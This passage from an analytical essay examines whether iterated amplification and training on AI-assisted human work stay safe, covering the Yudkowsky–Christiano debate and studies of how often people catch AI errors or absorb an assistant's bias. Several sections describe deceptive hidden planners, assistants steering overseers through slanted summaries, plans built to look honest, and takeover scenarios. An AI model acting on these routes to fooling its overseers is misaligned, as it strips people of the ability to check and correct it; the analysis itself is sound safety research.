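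When the imitation is inexact, how much of this protection remains depends on the kind of error. A model that behaved just like Christiano with five fewer IQ points would be about as trustworthy as he is. A model whose outputs are numerically close to a person's could still be dangerous, because small changes chosen by an adversary can do great damage. Yudkowsky is most worried about a model that a human can't tell apart from a person. Such a model could still differ from the person in properties the human judge can't detect, and there may be a great many of those.

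Exact imitation is also harder than it sounds. Building a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is easier than building one whose play a scholar could not distinguish from Shusaku's. A model that could imitate a person in every respect would need all of that person's abilities and probably some others, so Yudkowsky concludes that developers would have to trust a very powerful AI before the first round began. The task also grows over the rounds. A model of fixed size may be able to imitate one person, but it eventually has to imitate seven, then 1,023, and at some point it will lack the capacity.

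Christiano accepts most of this. The plan relies on informed oversight and on methods for finding rare failures rather than on perfect imitation. Christiano wants an imitation that won't start working towards some harmful end, even if it is much less capable than the original and makes mistakes "all over the place".

Developers could compare the model with real people and discard it if it differs, but Yudkowsky calculates that this could take millions of comparisons. Suppose a large group of overseers exchanges a quadrillion messages, and a hostile model needs to replace only a billion of them, or one in a million. To do so, it has to shift only a millionth of its predicted probability away from what people really write, so each comparison with a real person multiplies the odds that it is honest by 0.999999. After a million comparisons, those odds have fallen to 37% of what they were, and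 reducing them by a factor of about a thousand takes seven million. If each comparison takes a day of someone's work, those seven million comparisons take 19,000 years of work. Christiano replied that a cleverer method could probably expose each bad model with a small, fixed number of comparisons, but by then he had become pessimistic about the scheme that needed them, in which a very large collection of models would check one another.

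In the unintended loop, hidden properties can enter before imitation begins. Suppose the coding tool adds a line to the date function that sends customer names to an outside server, and the programmer doesn't notice. The line is now part of the demonstration, so a perfect imitation will reproduce it. Yudkowsky's problem therefore comes up twice, when the programmer checks the tool's work and when the company checks the new model, and better imitation solves only the second.

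Imitation can also fail to capture how people learn over long periods. A recording of a programmer's afternoon shows what the programmer could do that day, but not how they would learn an unfamiliar system over three months, so a model trained on many such afternoons may be unable to improve as a person does. Longer recordings and better training methods might fix this. If developers add another method of learning instead, the model stops being a pure imitator once it has used that method for a while. For example, if a program learns by imitation to play a video game kindly and then keeps practising for points, it will probably stop being kind wherever kindness lowers its score.

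### Safe parts and the whole

Premise 2 doesn't follow from the safety of the parts. Langlois's objection to security amplification applies here too, because people who each follow a few simple rules can together carry out any computation, including one that runs a harmful AI. Even if they are all kind and honest, that doesn't affect the result, because none of them understands enough to act on those values. Yudkowsky calls such a group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, without understanding the language.

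Yudkowsky asks whether a group of people who each work for a single day, long enough to learn algebra but not calculus, could invent a method for training neural networks that uses second derivatives. If they can do it only by following steps that none of them understands, nobody in the group could notice that someone is using the method for harm.

Christiano replies that a group becomes unsafe only if something in it is searching for ways to achieve a harmful end. The plan is to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. Christiano agrees that well-meaning members could still set up a harmful search by accident, and that IDA would then be "back to square one". The disagreement is over how much difficult thinking people can do in small, comprehensible pieces, and Christiano proposed to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

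There are reasons from computer science to doubt that splitting a task always works. Many computations have to happen in order because each step needs the result of the one before, so two people working side by side for three months cannot always do what one person does in six. Taking turns doesn't fully solve this, because the second person has only the notes that the first one left. But people can inspect a task that is broken into pieces they can follow. If a group working this way gave a harmful answer, an investigator could trace it back to the question where things went wrong, which is impossible with a single large network that nobody can see into.

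The same problem can arise in ordinary work, without any strange bureaucracy. Suppose one programmer and a coding tool write a function that fills in missing invoice dates with 1 January 1970, a common default in computing. A second programmer uses the same tool to write a program that sends a legal warning about any invoice more than 90 days old. Both programs work as intended, but when a company combines them, every customer whose invoice lacks a date gets a legal warning. A model trained on the two repositories learns from code that is sound in isolation, and neither repository shows the harm.

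### Greater powers and the people who use them

Whether a system is safe usually depends on the tasks it is given and the actions it can take. A spam filter that can only move messages between folders is safe in a sense that would no longer apply if it could also send messages. Let T[n] be the tasks that people give to A[n], and P[n] the actions it can take. A developer may be able to show that if A[n] is safe on T[n] with P[n], then A[n+1] is also safe on T[n] with P[n]. But developers train A[n+1] to give it T[n+1] and P[n+1]. The induction works only if A[n+1] is safe on T[n+1] with P[n+1], and its safety on the earlier tasks may be little evidence of this.

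For example, a tool that suggests one line at a time cannot do much damage to a customer's records, but its successor may have permission to rewrite the whole database. The successor could handle every task the first tool did just as safely and still lack the information that a table marked "temporary" holds the customer's only copy of last year's accounts. Splitting work into small pieces loses this kind of context, and if H has to supply it with every piece, splitting the work saves very little.

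Christiano answers that the property to preserve is corrigibility. A corrigible assistant will ask about the table before deleting it, even if it has never seen such a table before, but only if it recognizes that there is something to ask about. A more modest defence is to stop after a few rounds and use the resulting system to help people with the unsolved parts of AI safety. This requires a weaker guarantee, because safety has to carry over through, say, ten rounds rather than a thousand.

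H's own safety also depends on how much power H has. Most people behave decently among others with about as much power as they have, but the historical record of people with far more power than everyone around them is much less reassuring. A system that does the work of a thousand people and obeys one person would give that person this kind of power. The unintended loop is safer in this respect as long as millions of people have access to similar tools, because no single H controls the result.

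H's judgment may also change over the rounds because the assistants affect it, whereas premise 2 treats it as fixed and good. After enough rounds, H can no longer check the work directly and has to rely on the assistants' summaries and forecasts. Whoever writes the summaries can push H towards almost any decision without saying anything false, by choosing what to put first. The assistants don't need to conspire, because a bias they all share has the same effect. H's wishes are also partly vague and partly contradictory, so the way an assistant phrases a question can determine what H ends up wanting.

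One remedy is to limit what the assistant can tell the person. Suppose a programmer can keep some old code that reads 60% of the customers' files, or switch to new code that an assistant recommends. The files come in ten equally common types, and only the assistant can find a test file of each type. If it supplies seven test files and the new code passes on all of them, the new code reads at least 70% of files even if it fails on the other three types, so the programmer can safely switch. If the assistant supplies only five, the programmer should assume that it may have held back the failures, and keep the old code. But if the programmer knows that the assistant couldn't examine the other five types, and the new code has an even chance of working on each, it can be expected to read 75% of files, and switching makes sense again. The programmer doesn't have to trust the assistant in any of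 these cases.

A person who followed rules like these could take help from an assistant somewhat more capable than themselves. Developers could then train a model to imitate the pair, replace the person with that model, and give it a slightly better assistant. This would be a variant of IDA in which the extra ability comes from the assistant and the person's rules keep the assistant from doing harm. The theory behind such rules is mostly unwritten, and language models make it harder to write. The rules depend on knowing what the assistant could not have worked out, but a language model may have absorbed the results of an enormous amount of computation during training. Current coding tools have no such limits, and they are useful mostly because they can propose anything.

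### Choosing what one likes

Selection can undermine the induction even if every premise looks true in each round. Suppose H asks ten copies of A[n] for a plan to move the customer's data to a new system, reads the plans one by one, and stops at the first one that seems good. Developers then train A[n+1] on the plan H kept, so it learns to produce plans that quickly seem good to H. After several rounds, the models could be much better at pleasing H than at moving data, and H would be using copies of the same models to look for the problem.

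Checking plans for signs of manipulation doesn't necessarily help, because the plans that pass will be the ones that show none. These include honest plans, but a dishonest plan designed to look honest may be more likely to pass than an honest plan made without regard to how it looks.

A defender of IDA can reply that pure imitation makes this problem slow to develop. The ten copies all imitate H, so at first their plans differ only as much as H's own plans might differ from one day to the next, and choosing among them is no worse than H choosing among several of H's own drafts. H can also read all ten plans before deciding, or pick at random among those that are good enough. These precautions are sensible, but people found this problem after thinking about the scheme for a short time, and repairing each fault as someone thinks of it gives little assurance that there are no more.

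The people in the loop may also make their work persuasive on purpose. An overseer who knows that later models will copy the work, and who distrusts the people who will use those models, has a reason to fill the work with whatever would persuade those people, and might even think this was right. Knowing that a model will learn from the work was supposed to make H more careful, but it can also make H more political. Most programmers aren't thinking about later models, which protects the unintended loop from this fault. The loop has no similar protection from ordinary selection, since people constantly keep the suggestions they like.

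### Would a person with an AI tool still be safe to imitate?

Cohen and Hutter (*AI Magazine*, November 2025) defend premise 3 for the worst outcome, human extinction, by arguing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. Does this argument still hold if the humans were using capable AI tools?

Nobody with an AI tool has taken control of humanity, so a model trained on the work of AI-assisted people has no such event to copy. But this record is much thinner than the one for unaided people, which covers all of history and includes many who wanted to rule the world and failed. People have had capable AI tools for only a few years, and the tools kept changing during that time. Ambitious people in the past failed partly because they lacked the ability to do what they wanted, and better tools make that less of an obstacle. The record also has to start again in each round, because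 a model that imitates people using M[n] can draw only on what those people did. Once the company releases it as M[n+1], people will use it to do things that nobody did with M[n].

Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments that an advanced imitator might still be dangerous. Several of their answers depend on the training data coming from humans, and these are the answers that change when the demonstrators have AI help.

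One of the six comes from the AI researcher David Krueger. It is often simpler to describe an action as the best way to achieve X than as a human's attempt to achieve it. An imitator biased toward simple explanations might therefore learn to pursue X as effectively as possible, which might involve taking control of everything that could interfere. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has to explain all of its training data, and that a theory in which people act like people in most situations but like perfect planners in a few would be "curiously cumbersome". They add that humans can't recognize perfectly planned actions, so it is hard to see how anyone would assemble a data set of them.

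With assisted work, the cumbersome theory is partly true, because most examples come from people but some come from a tool trained to maximise reward. A predictor now does better if it learns both kinds of behaviour and when to expect each. Krueger's conclusion doesn't follow, since the tool's actions are far from perfect planning, but the reply no longer rules it out as clearly. Even with purely human data, training could include a risky period, because a neural network might learn that people plan before it learns how lazily and inconsistently they do it. Cohen's general answer is that observations of real people quickly eliminate any theory that predicts a takeover. This is convincing for a finished model, but less so for one halfway through training.

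The writer Gwern Branwen suggested another way disaster could happen, in which a model treats its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter question why it would believe this when humans on Earth wrote the text. Even if it did, they argue, a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that author would write a story whose plan is too vague to work. Both parts of this answer get weaker as AI writes more of the text, because "an AI wrote this" is then true of some of the training data. An author with a capable assistant may also put a better plan into the story than the author could alone.

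Cohen and Hutter's answer to the fear of deceptive models depends less on who wrote the data. The fear is that a planner hidden inside the network will let an accurate imitation of a human through during training, so that developers leave the planner alone, and will act for itself later. Cohen and Hutter reply that the planner only has to approve the imitation during training, and "a rock could do that". Training would therefore tend to repurpose that part of the network or gradually remove it. They admit that this depends on how developers build the network. The argument also applies only to imitation. If developers then train the network with rewards for good results, planning helps earn those rewards, so training would tend to keep the part that plans.

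Cohen and Hutter also make this distinction. They think regulators can treat imitation learners more lightly than systems that plan over the long term to maximize a reward, which they consider a real threat to human survival. The models in people's coding tools are a mixture of the two, so it would be a mistake to apply the reassuring conclusion about imitation learners to a loop that runs through those models. That conclusion applies best to the part of the training data in which people made the decisions.

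### Predicting text that an AI wrote

A model trained on public text learns to predict what comes next, whoever wrote it. For most of the history of writing, that meant predicting what people would write. As AI writes more of what people publish, it increasingly means predicting AI output too, and the model may be unable to distinguish human writing from AI writing.

Suppose AI wrote 40% of the technical reports in the training data. A model that predicts such a report accurately will write like an AI about 40% of the time. Now suppose a user asks for an exceptionally thorough report, and that 20% of the AI-written reports in the data are that thorough but only 5% of those that people wrote. Of all the thorough reports, AI wrote

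0.4 × 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 73%.

A user who asks for better work is unknowingly asking for a better imitation of an AI. If the AI that wrote those reports had a harmful tendency, an accurate prediction will include it. This is especially a problem when people want a predictor to exceed human ability, because the further a request goes beyond that ability, the more likely it is that only an AI could have produced the answer.

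The risk also depends on how far in the future the predicted work is set. If a developer asks a model what a researcher would write after ten years of work on a problem, an accurate prediction has to allow for the possibility that an AI will have taken over the researcher's job by then, or something worse. IDA reduces this risk by asking for many short pieces of work. The model predicts what the researcher would write today, then what the same researcher would write today after reading those notes, and so on, so the notes accumulate while the imagined date hardly changes. However, an AI might already be influencing the researcher's work today, and every copy in the tree would repeat that influence.

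In the unintended loop, each new model trains on more recent text than the last. Developers could ask the model for work from before AI tools became common, but its output would then not cover newer programming languages or events. They could also label the training data and ask for text that people wrote unaided, but the model would then predict text with that label, including any AI-assisted work that people had passed off as their own.

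## Experiments on people working with AI tools

Researchers can test the amplification step directly, since they need only people, a tool and a task. Most ask whether people do better with the tool than without it. The results of repeated rounds of amplification and distillation also depend on how people using the tool compare with the tool alone. The next model is trained on what the person and tool produce together, so if the tool does better alone, its unedited output would have been better training data.

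### Whether the pair does better

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which puts the average assisted person ahead of roughly 74% of unassisted people. But people with AI did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two did better alone.

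The benefit of pairing people with AI depends largely on which is better at the task alone. In the meta-analysis, pairs outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One team whose work it included kept the AI's accuracy and the kind of participants the same across different tasks, and got opposite results.

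| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, amplification gets harder in later rounds. When a tool that started out worse than its users overtakes them, it moves from the first row of this table to the second, and its users start to make some of its work worse instead of improving it.

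The meta-analysis is a better guide to ordinary work than to IDA. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision, whereas H in IDA splits up a task and hands out the pieces. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their pairs outperformed the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.22 standard deviations on average, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a loss. Results across the meta-analysis also depended on the kind of task. Pairs did worse than their better member when they chose among fixed options (−0.27) and may have done better when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19, not clearly different from zero). The work most likely to end up in later models' training data, code and prose, falls in the more promising category, but only about a tenth of the results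 came from tasks of that kind.

Newer medical trials show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI second opinions, summarizes three of them. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In another, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In the third, from 2026, doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but they did not clearly beat the AI alone.

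*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answers and citations from an AI system called CORA and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse with help. The published counts imply that CORA itself was right 87.5% of the time. A model trained on the doctors' final answers would therefore learn from a less accurate source than CORA.

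The clearest gain comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both kinds of screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Cancers found between screenings were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but that difference could be chance. The radiologists also had less reading to do with AI.

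The trial had no group that AI screened alone, so it can't show what the radiologists added. But the set-up has two advantages over most AI-assisted work. The AI mainly directed the radiologists' attention, and a radiologist still read every scan. Also, a missed cancer is usually discovered later, so a developer could train the next model on patients' outcomes as well as the radiologists' decisions.

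People who are less accurate than an AI can still improve the combined result, because they make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, which found that groups of people and AI models together were more accurate than people or models alone because their errors partly cancelled out. Voting among assistants with independent errors works for the same reason. The benefit disappears if the person adopts the AI's answer before forming their own, because the group then has only one opinion.

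### How many errors people catch

Chanda and colleagues published enough detail to work out a catch rate. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors had given the right answer in 48 of those cases before they saw CORA's, and they kept that answer in 31 of them. The catch rate was therefore 31/92, or about 34%.

In the other 44 cases, the doctor and CORA were both wrong at first, and none of the doctors ended up with the right answer. So the doctors caught CORA's errors only when their own first answer was right. Ideally, a reviewer of AI-assisted work would also be able to work out the right answer by examining the AI's wrong one.

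CORA's citations may have made doctors more likely to give up correct answers. Doctors who had started out right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and a doctor who already believed CORA may have judged its citations more kindly, so the citations may not be the cause. Still, doctors rejected CORA's mistakes less often when the mistakes looked well sourced, and those mistakes would also look the most trustworthy in a training set.

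People catch even fewer errors when a tool gives them the answer before they have worked on the question. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven reasoning problems, each with an obvious but wrong answer. (In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) In the first experiment, 238 people could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and another 121 worked alone. For each problem, the researchers randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

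People consulted the chatbot on about half the problems. They overrode only 20% of the wrong answers it gave them. They also overrode 7% of the correct ones, so not all of that 20% was good judgment.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though half of what it told them was wrong. Time pressure does not seem to be the main reason they accepted wrong answers. In a second experiment, people followed the chatbot's wrong answers 72% of the time when they had 30 seconds per problem and 75% of the time when they had no limit. In a third, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback after each answer made them less likely to accept wrong ones, but did not stop them from doing so. Across all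 three experiments, people overruled 19.7% of the wrong answers, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*.

Specialists can be better at catching an AI's mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists reviewed lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and a pathologist adopted its mistake in 12 of those 120, or 10%. In the dermatology study, doctors gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 of 92 cases, nearly twice that rate. The pathology figures don't show how many of the AI's mistakes the pathologists caught, because they may have got some of the other 108 readings wrong without the AI's influence.

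Data labelling matters especially here because developers often use labels directly to train or test later models. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) paid 410 online workers to label quotations from community conversations, half from New York on health and COVID-19 vaccination and half from Boston on local problems such as housing and street violence. Five workers labelled each quotation, and the majority decided its labels. For the 200 New York quotations, the majority chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen when the workers saw no suggestions. When they saw GPT-4's labels first, the majority accepted 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them.

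If the unaided majority was right, 60% of GPT-4's labels were wrong. The workers who saw them rejected at most 19% of all its labels. Even if every rejected label was wrong, they caught at most 32% of the wrong labels (19/60), and at most 22% with the most persuasive display. This may underrate the assisted workers, because the task was subjective and unaided workers often disagreed with one another, so some of GPT-4's labels may have been better than the majority's.

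| Study | Task | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology questions | 34% |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Labelling quotations | At most 22–32% |
| Shaw and Nave | Reasoning problems, first experiment | 20%, counting every override |

All of these are below the 50% at which a tool's mistakes stop multiplying when each person consults two copies of it.

A low catch rate can also go unnoticed when the assisted labels are used to test the model. A developer who tested GPT-4 against the labels people made with its help would see its score rise from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, although GPT-4 had not changed. The label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data went to 4 of the 200 quotations when annotators worked alone and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. A model trained on the assisted labels would learn GPT-4's use of that category,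 even though five people had approved the labels.

As a precaution, developers can ask for the person's answer first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels text in several languages, shows annotators the model's labels only after they have made their own. The doctors in the dermatology study also answered first and still gave up many right answers, so answering first doesn't prevent bad changes of mind. But it does record what the person thought before the tool influenced them, and a developer can train on that record instead.

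### Errors that the tool and the person share

Programmers often can't catch a security flaw in an AI tool's code because they would have left the same flaw in their own. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers do one task with GitHub's Copilot and another without AI. On the harder task, reading from a user's Gmail account, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot wrote working code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. The developers with Copilot also finished in 23 minutes on average, compared with 62 for the others.

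None of the code was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though the developers knew that the researchers would check its security. On the simpler task, opening an encrypted connection to a server, every developer left out the step that confirms the server's name, so nobody corrected Copilot when it omitted that step. Only two of the 44 deliberately asked Copilot about security.

Copilot could have corrected some of these flaws if anyone had asked it to review the code for security. When the researchers later reopened the saved sessions and requested such a review, Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases where the code allowed an outdated form of encryption, and 42% of the cases where it didn't check the server's name. In IDA, H would be chosen partly for requesting such reviews, whereas in the unintended loop the next model is trained mostly on sessions in which a competent professional published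 the code without requesting one.

In a larger study, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 159 developers built a small website with user accounts, using no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version. Working websites scored 1.81 out of 5 for security without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but the differences were not statistically significant. More experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code, though the correlation was weak (0.2).

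| Flaw | Without AI | With Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Stores passwords insecurely | 40% | 19% |
| Lets users slip commands to the database | 21% | 11% |
| Accepts input without proper checks | 83% | 84% |
| Lets other sites forge a user's requests | 96% | 95% |

Gemini seems to have helped developers avoid well-known mistakes that most training material warns against, but it made almost no difference to the flaws that nearly everyone left in without it. A model trained on these websites would learn to store passwords better than the unaided developers did, but most of its examples would be missing input checks, whether or not the developer had used Gemini.

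Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether AI makes code less secure overall. Mousavi and colleagues list one in which 47 students and professionals wrote less secure code with an early OpenAI model and overestimated how secure it was. In another, 58 students with AI wrote at most 10% more serious flaws. In a third, with 25 participants, Copilot improved security only on the harder problem. Across all of this work, the programmer's intention seems to carry over well into the code, which usually does what they wanted, but their caution carries over only where they think to apply it. In the example of the function that reads dates, the tool would probably help the programmer finish it, but perhaps neither would ask where the customer lives.

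These catch rates come from short tasks set by researchers, many of them for paid volunteers with no stake in the result. A programmer whose customer will complain about a wrong date has more reason to check. On the other hand, Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time, and someone whose tool is almost always right may get out of the habit of checking. The tools were mostly GPT-4, GPT-4o or models of similar age, which are older than those people use now. Newer tools make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to see, so e and c can both fall. The participants were also judging single answers or writing small programs. People have the most to check and the least time when they hand over a whole project, and none of these experiments measured how many errors they catch then.

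### What the tool puts into people's words and opinions

A tool can also influence work without making an error that anyone could catch. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others saw GPT-3's suggestions for how to continue whenever they paused, and could press a key to accept them word by word. The researchers had secretly instructed GPT-3 to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the finished texts.

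In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, Waldron (2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone, and were also more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion. The researchers made the bias deliberately strong by repeating the hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, so the assistant kept arguing its side even when the writer was arguing the other. A commercial writing tool may be biased by accident, but probably less persistently.

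Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people. The abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, again reports that people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions, about which people might hold firmer opinions than about social media. Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that neither warning people beforehand nor explaining the bias afterwards reduced the effect. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, and it occurred even in people who did not accept the suggested text.

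That last detail matters for anyone trying to keep a tool's influence out of training data. A company with a full log of a writing session could remove every word the writer accepted from the tool. But if the writer rejected the suggestions and still came to share the opinion in them, that opinion would remain in sentences the writer composed. A model trained on the text would then be imitating a person's sincere views, which the tool had helped shape.

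AI tools can shift simple perceptions too. In Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of 12 faces were more sad or more happy overall. They then saw a biased AI's answer and could change theirs. They switched in 32.7% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, and in only 0.3% where it agreed. So they resisted the AI about two times in three, a good deal more often than the people in Shaw and Nave's experiments, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. Even so, the AI made their own judgments more biased over 300 trials.

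There is less evidence about how AI tools affect the variety of people's work. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who wrote with suggestions produced shorter, more predictable texts and used more standard phrases. In Schroeder's labelling study, which found a related effect, all five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, and on 38% when the screen had already highlighted those labels. Researchers usually treat agreement between annotators as a sign that the labels are reliable, but much of the agreement here came from showing all five workers the same model's labels.

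Using tools from different companies might not restore the variety. Schroeder and colleagues also had Meta's Llama label the quotations, and its labels matched GPT-4's (0.62) better than either model's matched the unaided workers' (0.44 for Llama and 0.47 for GPT-4). If half the workers had seen Llama's suggestions and half GPT-4's, both halves' labels would probably have shifted in a similar direction. A model trained on those labels would have fewer examples of the unusual readings that some people gave unaided.

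### What people can do afterwards without the tool

IDA assumes that H brings the same judgment to every round. Experiments have found that real users can gain or lose skill as they work with a tool.

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from examples*, asked 2,238 people to rewrite badly written cover letters. After a short lesson on good writing, some practised with an AI tool that rewrote the letter for them, some practised alone, and some did not practise. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI. Those who practised with the tool did better than those who practised alone, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and still did better the next day, although they had typed only about a quarter as much during practice. When the researchers described the experiment to another 150 people, 65% predicted that practising alone would teach more.

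The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because GPT-4o graded the letters. Its grades agreed well with trained people's grades on a sample of 30. But when other readers compared pairs of letters and chose the one more likely to win an interview, they picked the AI-practice group's letters 54% of the time and the solo-practice group's 50%.

According to Shaw and Nave, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who repeatedly rely on AI during endoscopy can become worse at diagnosis without it. Lira and colleagues review earlier studies of AI tutors and chatbots in mathematics and programming, some of which found gains, some losses and some no effect.

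These results may be compatible. The cover-letter tool gave people a finished example of what they were trying to learn, which they could study. A tool that points out what to look for on a screen may give doctors less practice at looking for themselves. If that is the difference, programmers who closely read the code a tool writes might improve over several rounds, while those who only check whether it runs might get worse at spotting its mistakes. But a day is a short time to follow a skill, and nobody in the cover-letter study came to depend on the tool for their job.

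Lira and colleagues also found, in a second experiment with 2,003 people, that those who only read an AI-written letter improved as much as those who practised with the tool. They learned from the AI's example. The letters they wrote afterwards contained no AI text, and an accurate provenance record would name a person as the only author. A developer who selected such letters as unaided human writing, to keep the next model close to human practice, would still be including some of the tool's habits in the training data.

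## Experiments on what a model learns from AI-assisted work

A model trained on a person's finished work usually gets the text the person wrote, but not the information a tool gave them while they were writing it. Suppose a doctor answers nurses' questions about a drug. The right dose is 500 mg for patients whose kidneys work normally and 250 mg for everyone else, so before replying the doctor has an AI assistant fetch the patient's latest kidney test. The replies are short, confident and correct. If a company trains a model on the questions and replies alone, the model learns to give a dose in the same confident tone, but has no test result to base it on.

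The record leaves out the reason for each reply. A higher catch rate would not fix this, because the doctor has made no mistake. A record can also contain things that a reader would never notice, such as patterns left by the tool that helped write it.

### Guesses that look like facts

Suppose half the patients have normal kidneys, and the nurses' questions don't mention kidneys. A model that imitates the doctor accurately will write "500 mg" half the time and "250 mg" half the time, regardless of the patient's kidneys, so half its answers will be wrong. Whenever the doctor prescribed 500 mg, he or she also wrote that the patient needed no more kidney tests. Once the model has written "500 mg", it will probably write that sentence too, as though its own guess were evidence that the test was normal.

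In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the right one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and prizes, but the records omit what the expert knew. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, because a prize always followed in the records. It should predict a prize with a probability of 50%, because its own choice, unlike the expert's, is not evidence of where the prize is.

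The error can be large. Suppose the doctor gives the right dose 95% of the time. If the doctor wrote "500 mg", the probability that the patient's kidneys are normal is 95%. If the model wrote it, the probability is still 50%. Now the nurse adds that the patient's ankles are swollen, and suppose this is twice as likely when the kidneys are failing. The probability of normal kidneys should fall to 33%, but a model that treats its own "500 mg" as the doctor's would estimate 90%.

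Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitated an expert who knew the best machine and usually chose it. In two of three sample runs, the model treated its first few choices as the expert's and settled on a bad machine. When the researchers had it ignore its own choices and learn only from the payouts, it settled on the best machine in all three runs.

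Collecting more of the doctor's replies would not fix the problem, because the doctor knew the test result every time. The problem disappears if the record includes that result, or if the questions are detailed enough to reveal it. Another remedy is to let the model act and have the expert show, at each step, what they would have done. Logs of people correcting a tool's drafts come close to this, since they show what a person did after the tool had acted. But they may still omit what the person knew.

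Ortega and colleagues also considered what happens when developers train on web pages that include a model's text, and concluded that relearning from that text "will only confirm the model's biases". If a hospital publishes the model's guessed doses in a list of answered questions, the next model cannot distinguish them from doses a doctor looked up.

### Confidence without the evidence

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the doctor's case. They used two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher received each question along with extra material, such as an expert's demonstration. The student received only the question, produced an answer and a confidence estimate, and learned to match the teacher's predictions word by word.

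Let μ be the student's chance of answering a question correctly, and μ_T the teacher's chance with the extra material. The material helps, so on average μ_T is higher than μ. A student that copies the teacher's confidence will be overconfident, even if that confidence exactly matched the teacher's accuracy. In the example of the doctor who never errs, μ_T is 100% and μ is 50%.

These results are for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the last row of each group, the researchers corrected the confidence that the student learned to state.

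| Task | Training | Correct | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | None | 31.0% | 89.7% |
| | Ordinary distillation | 49.1% | 97.2% |
| | With corrected confidence | 50.0% | 38.2% |
| Using software tools | None | 64.7% | 97.1% |
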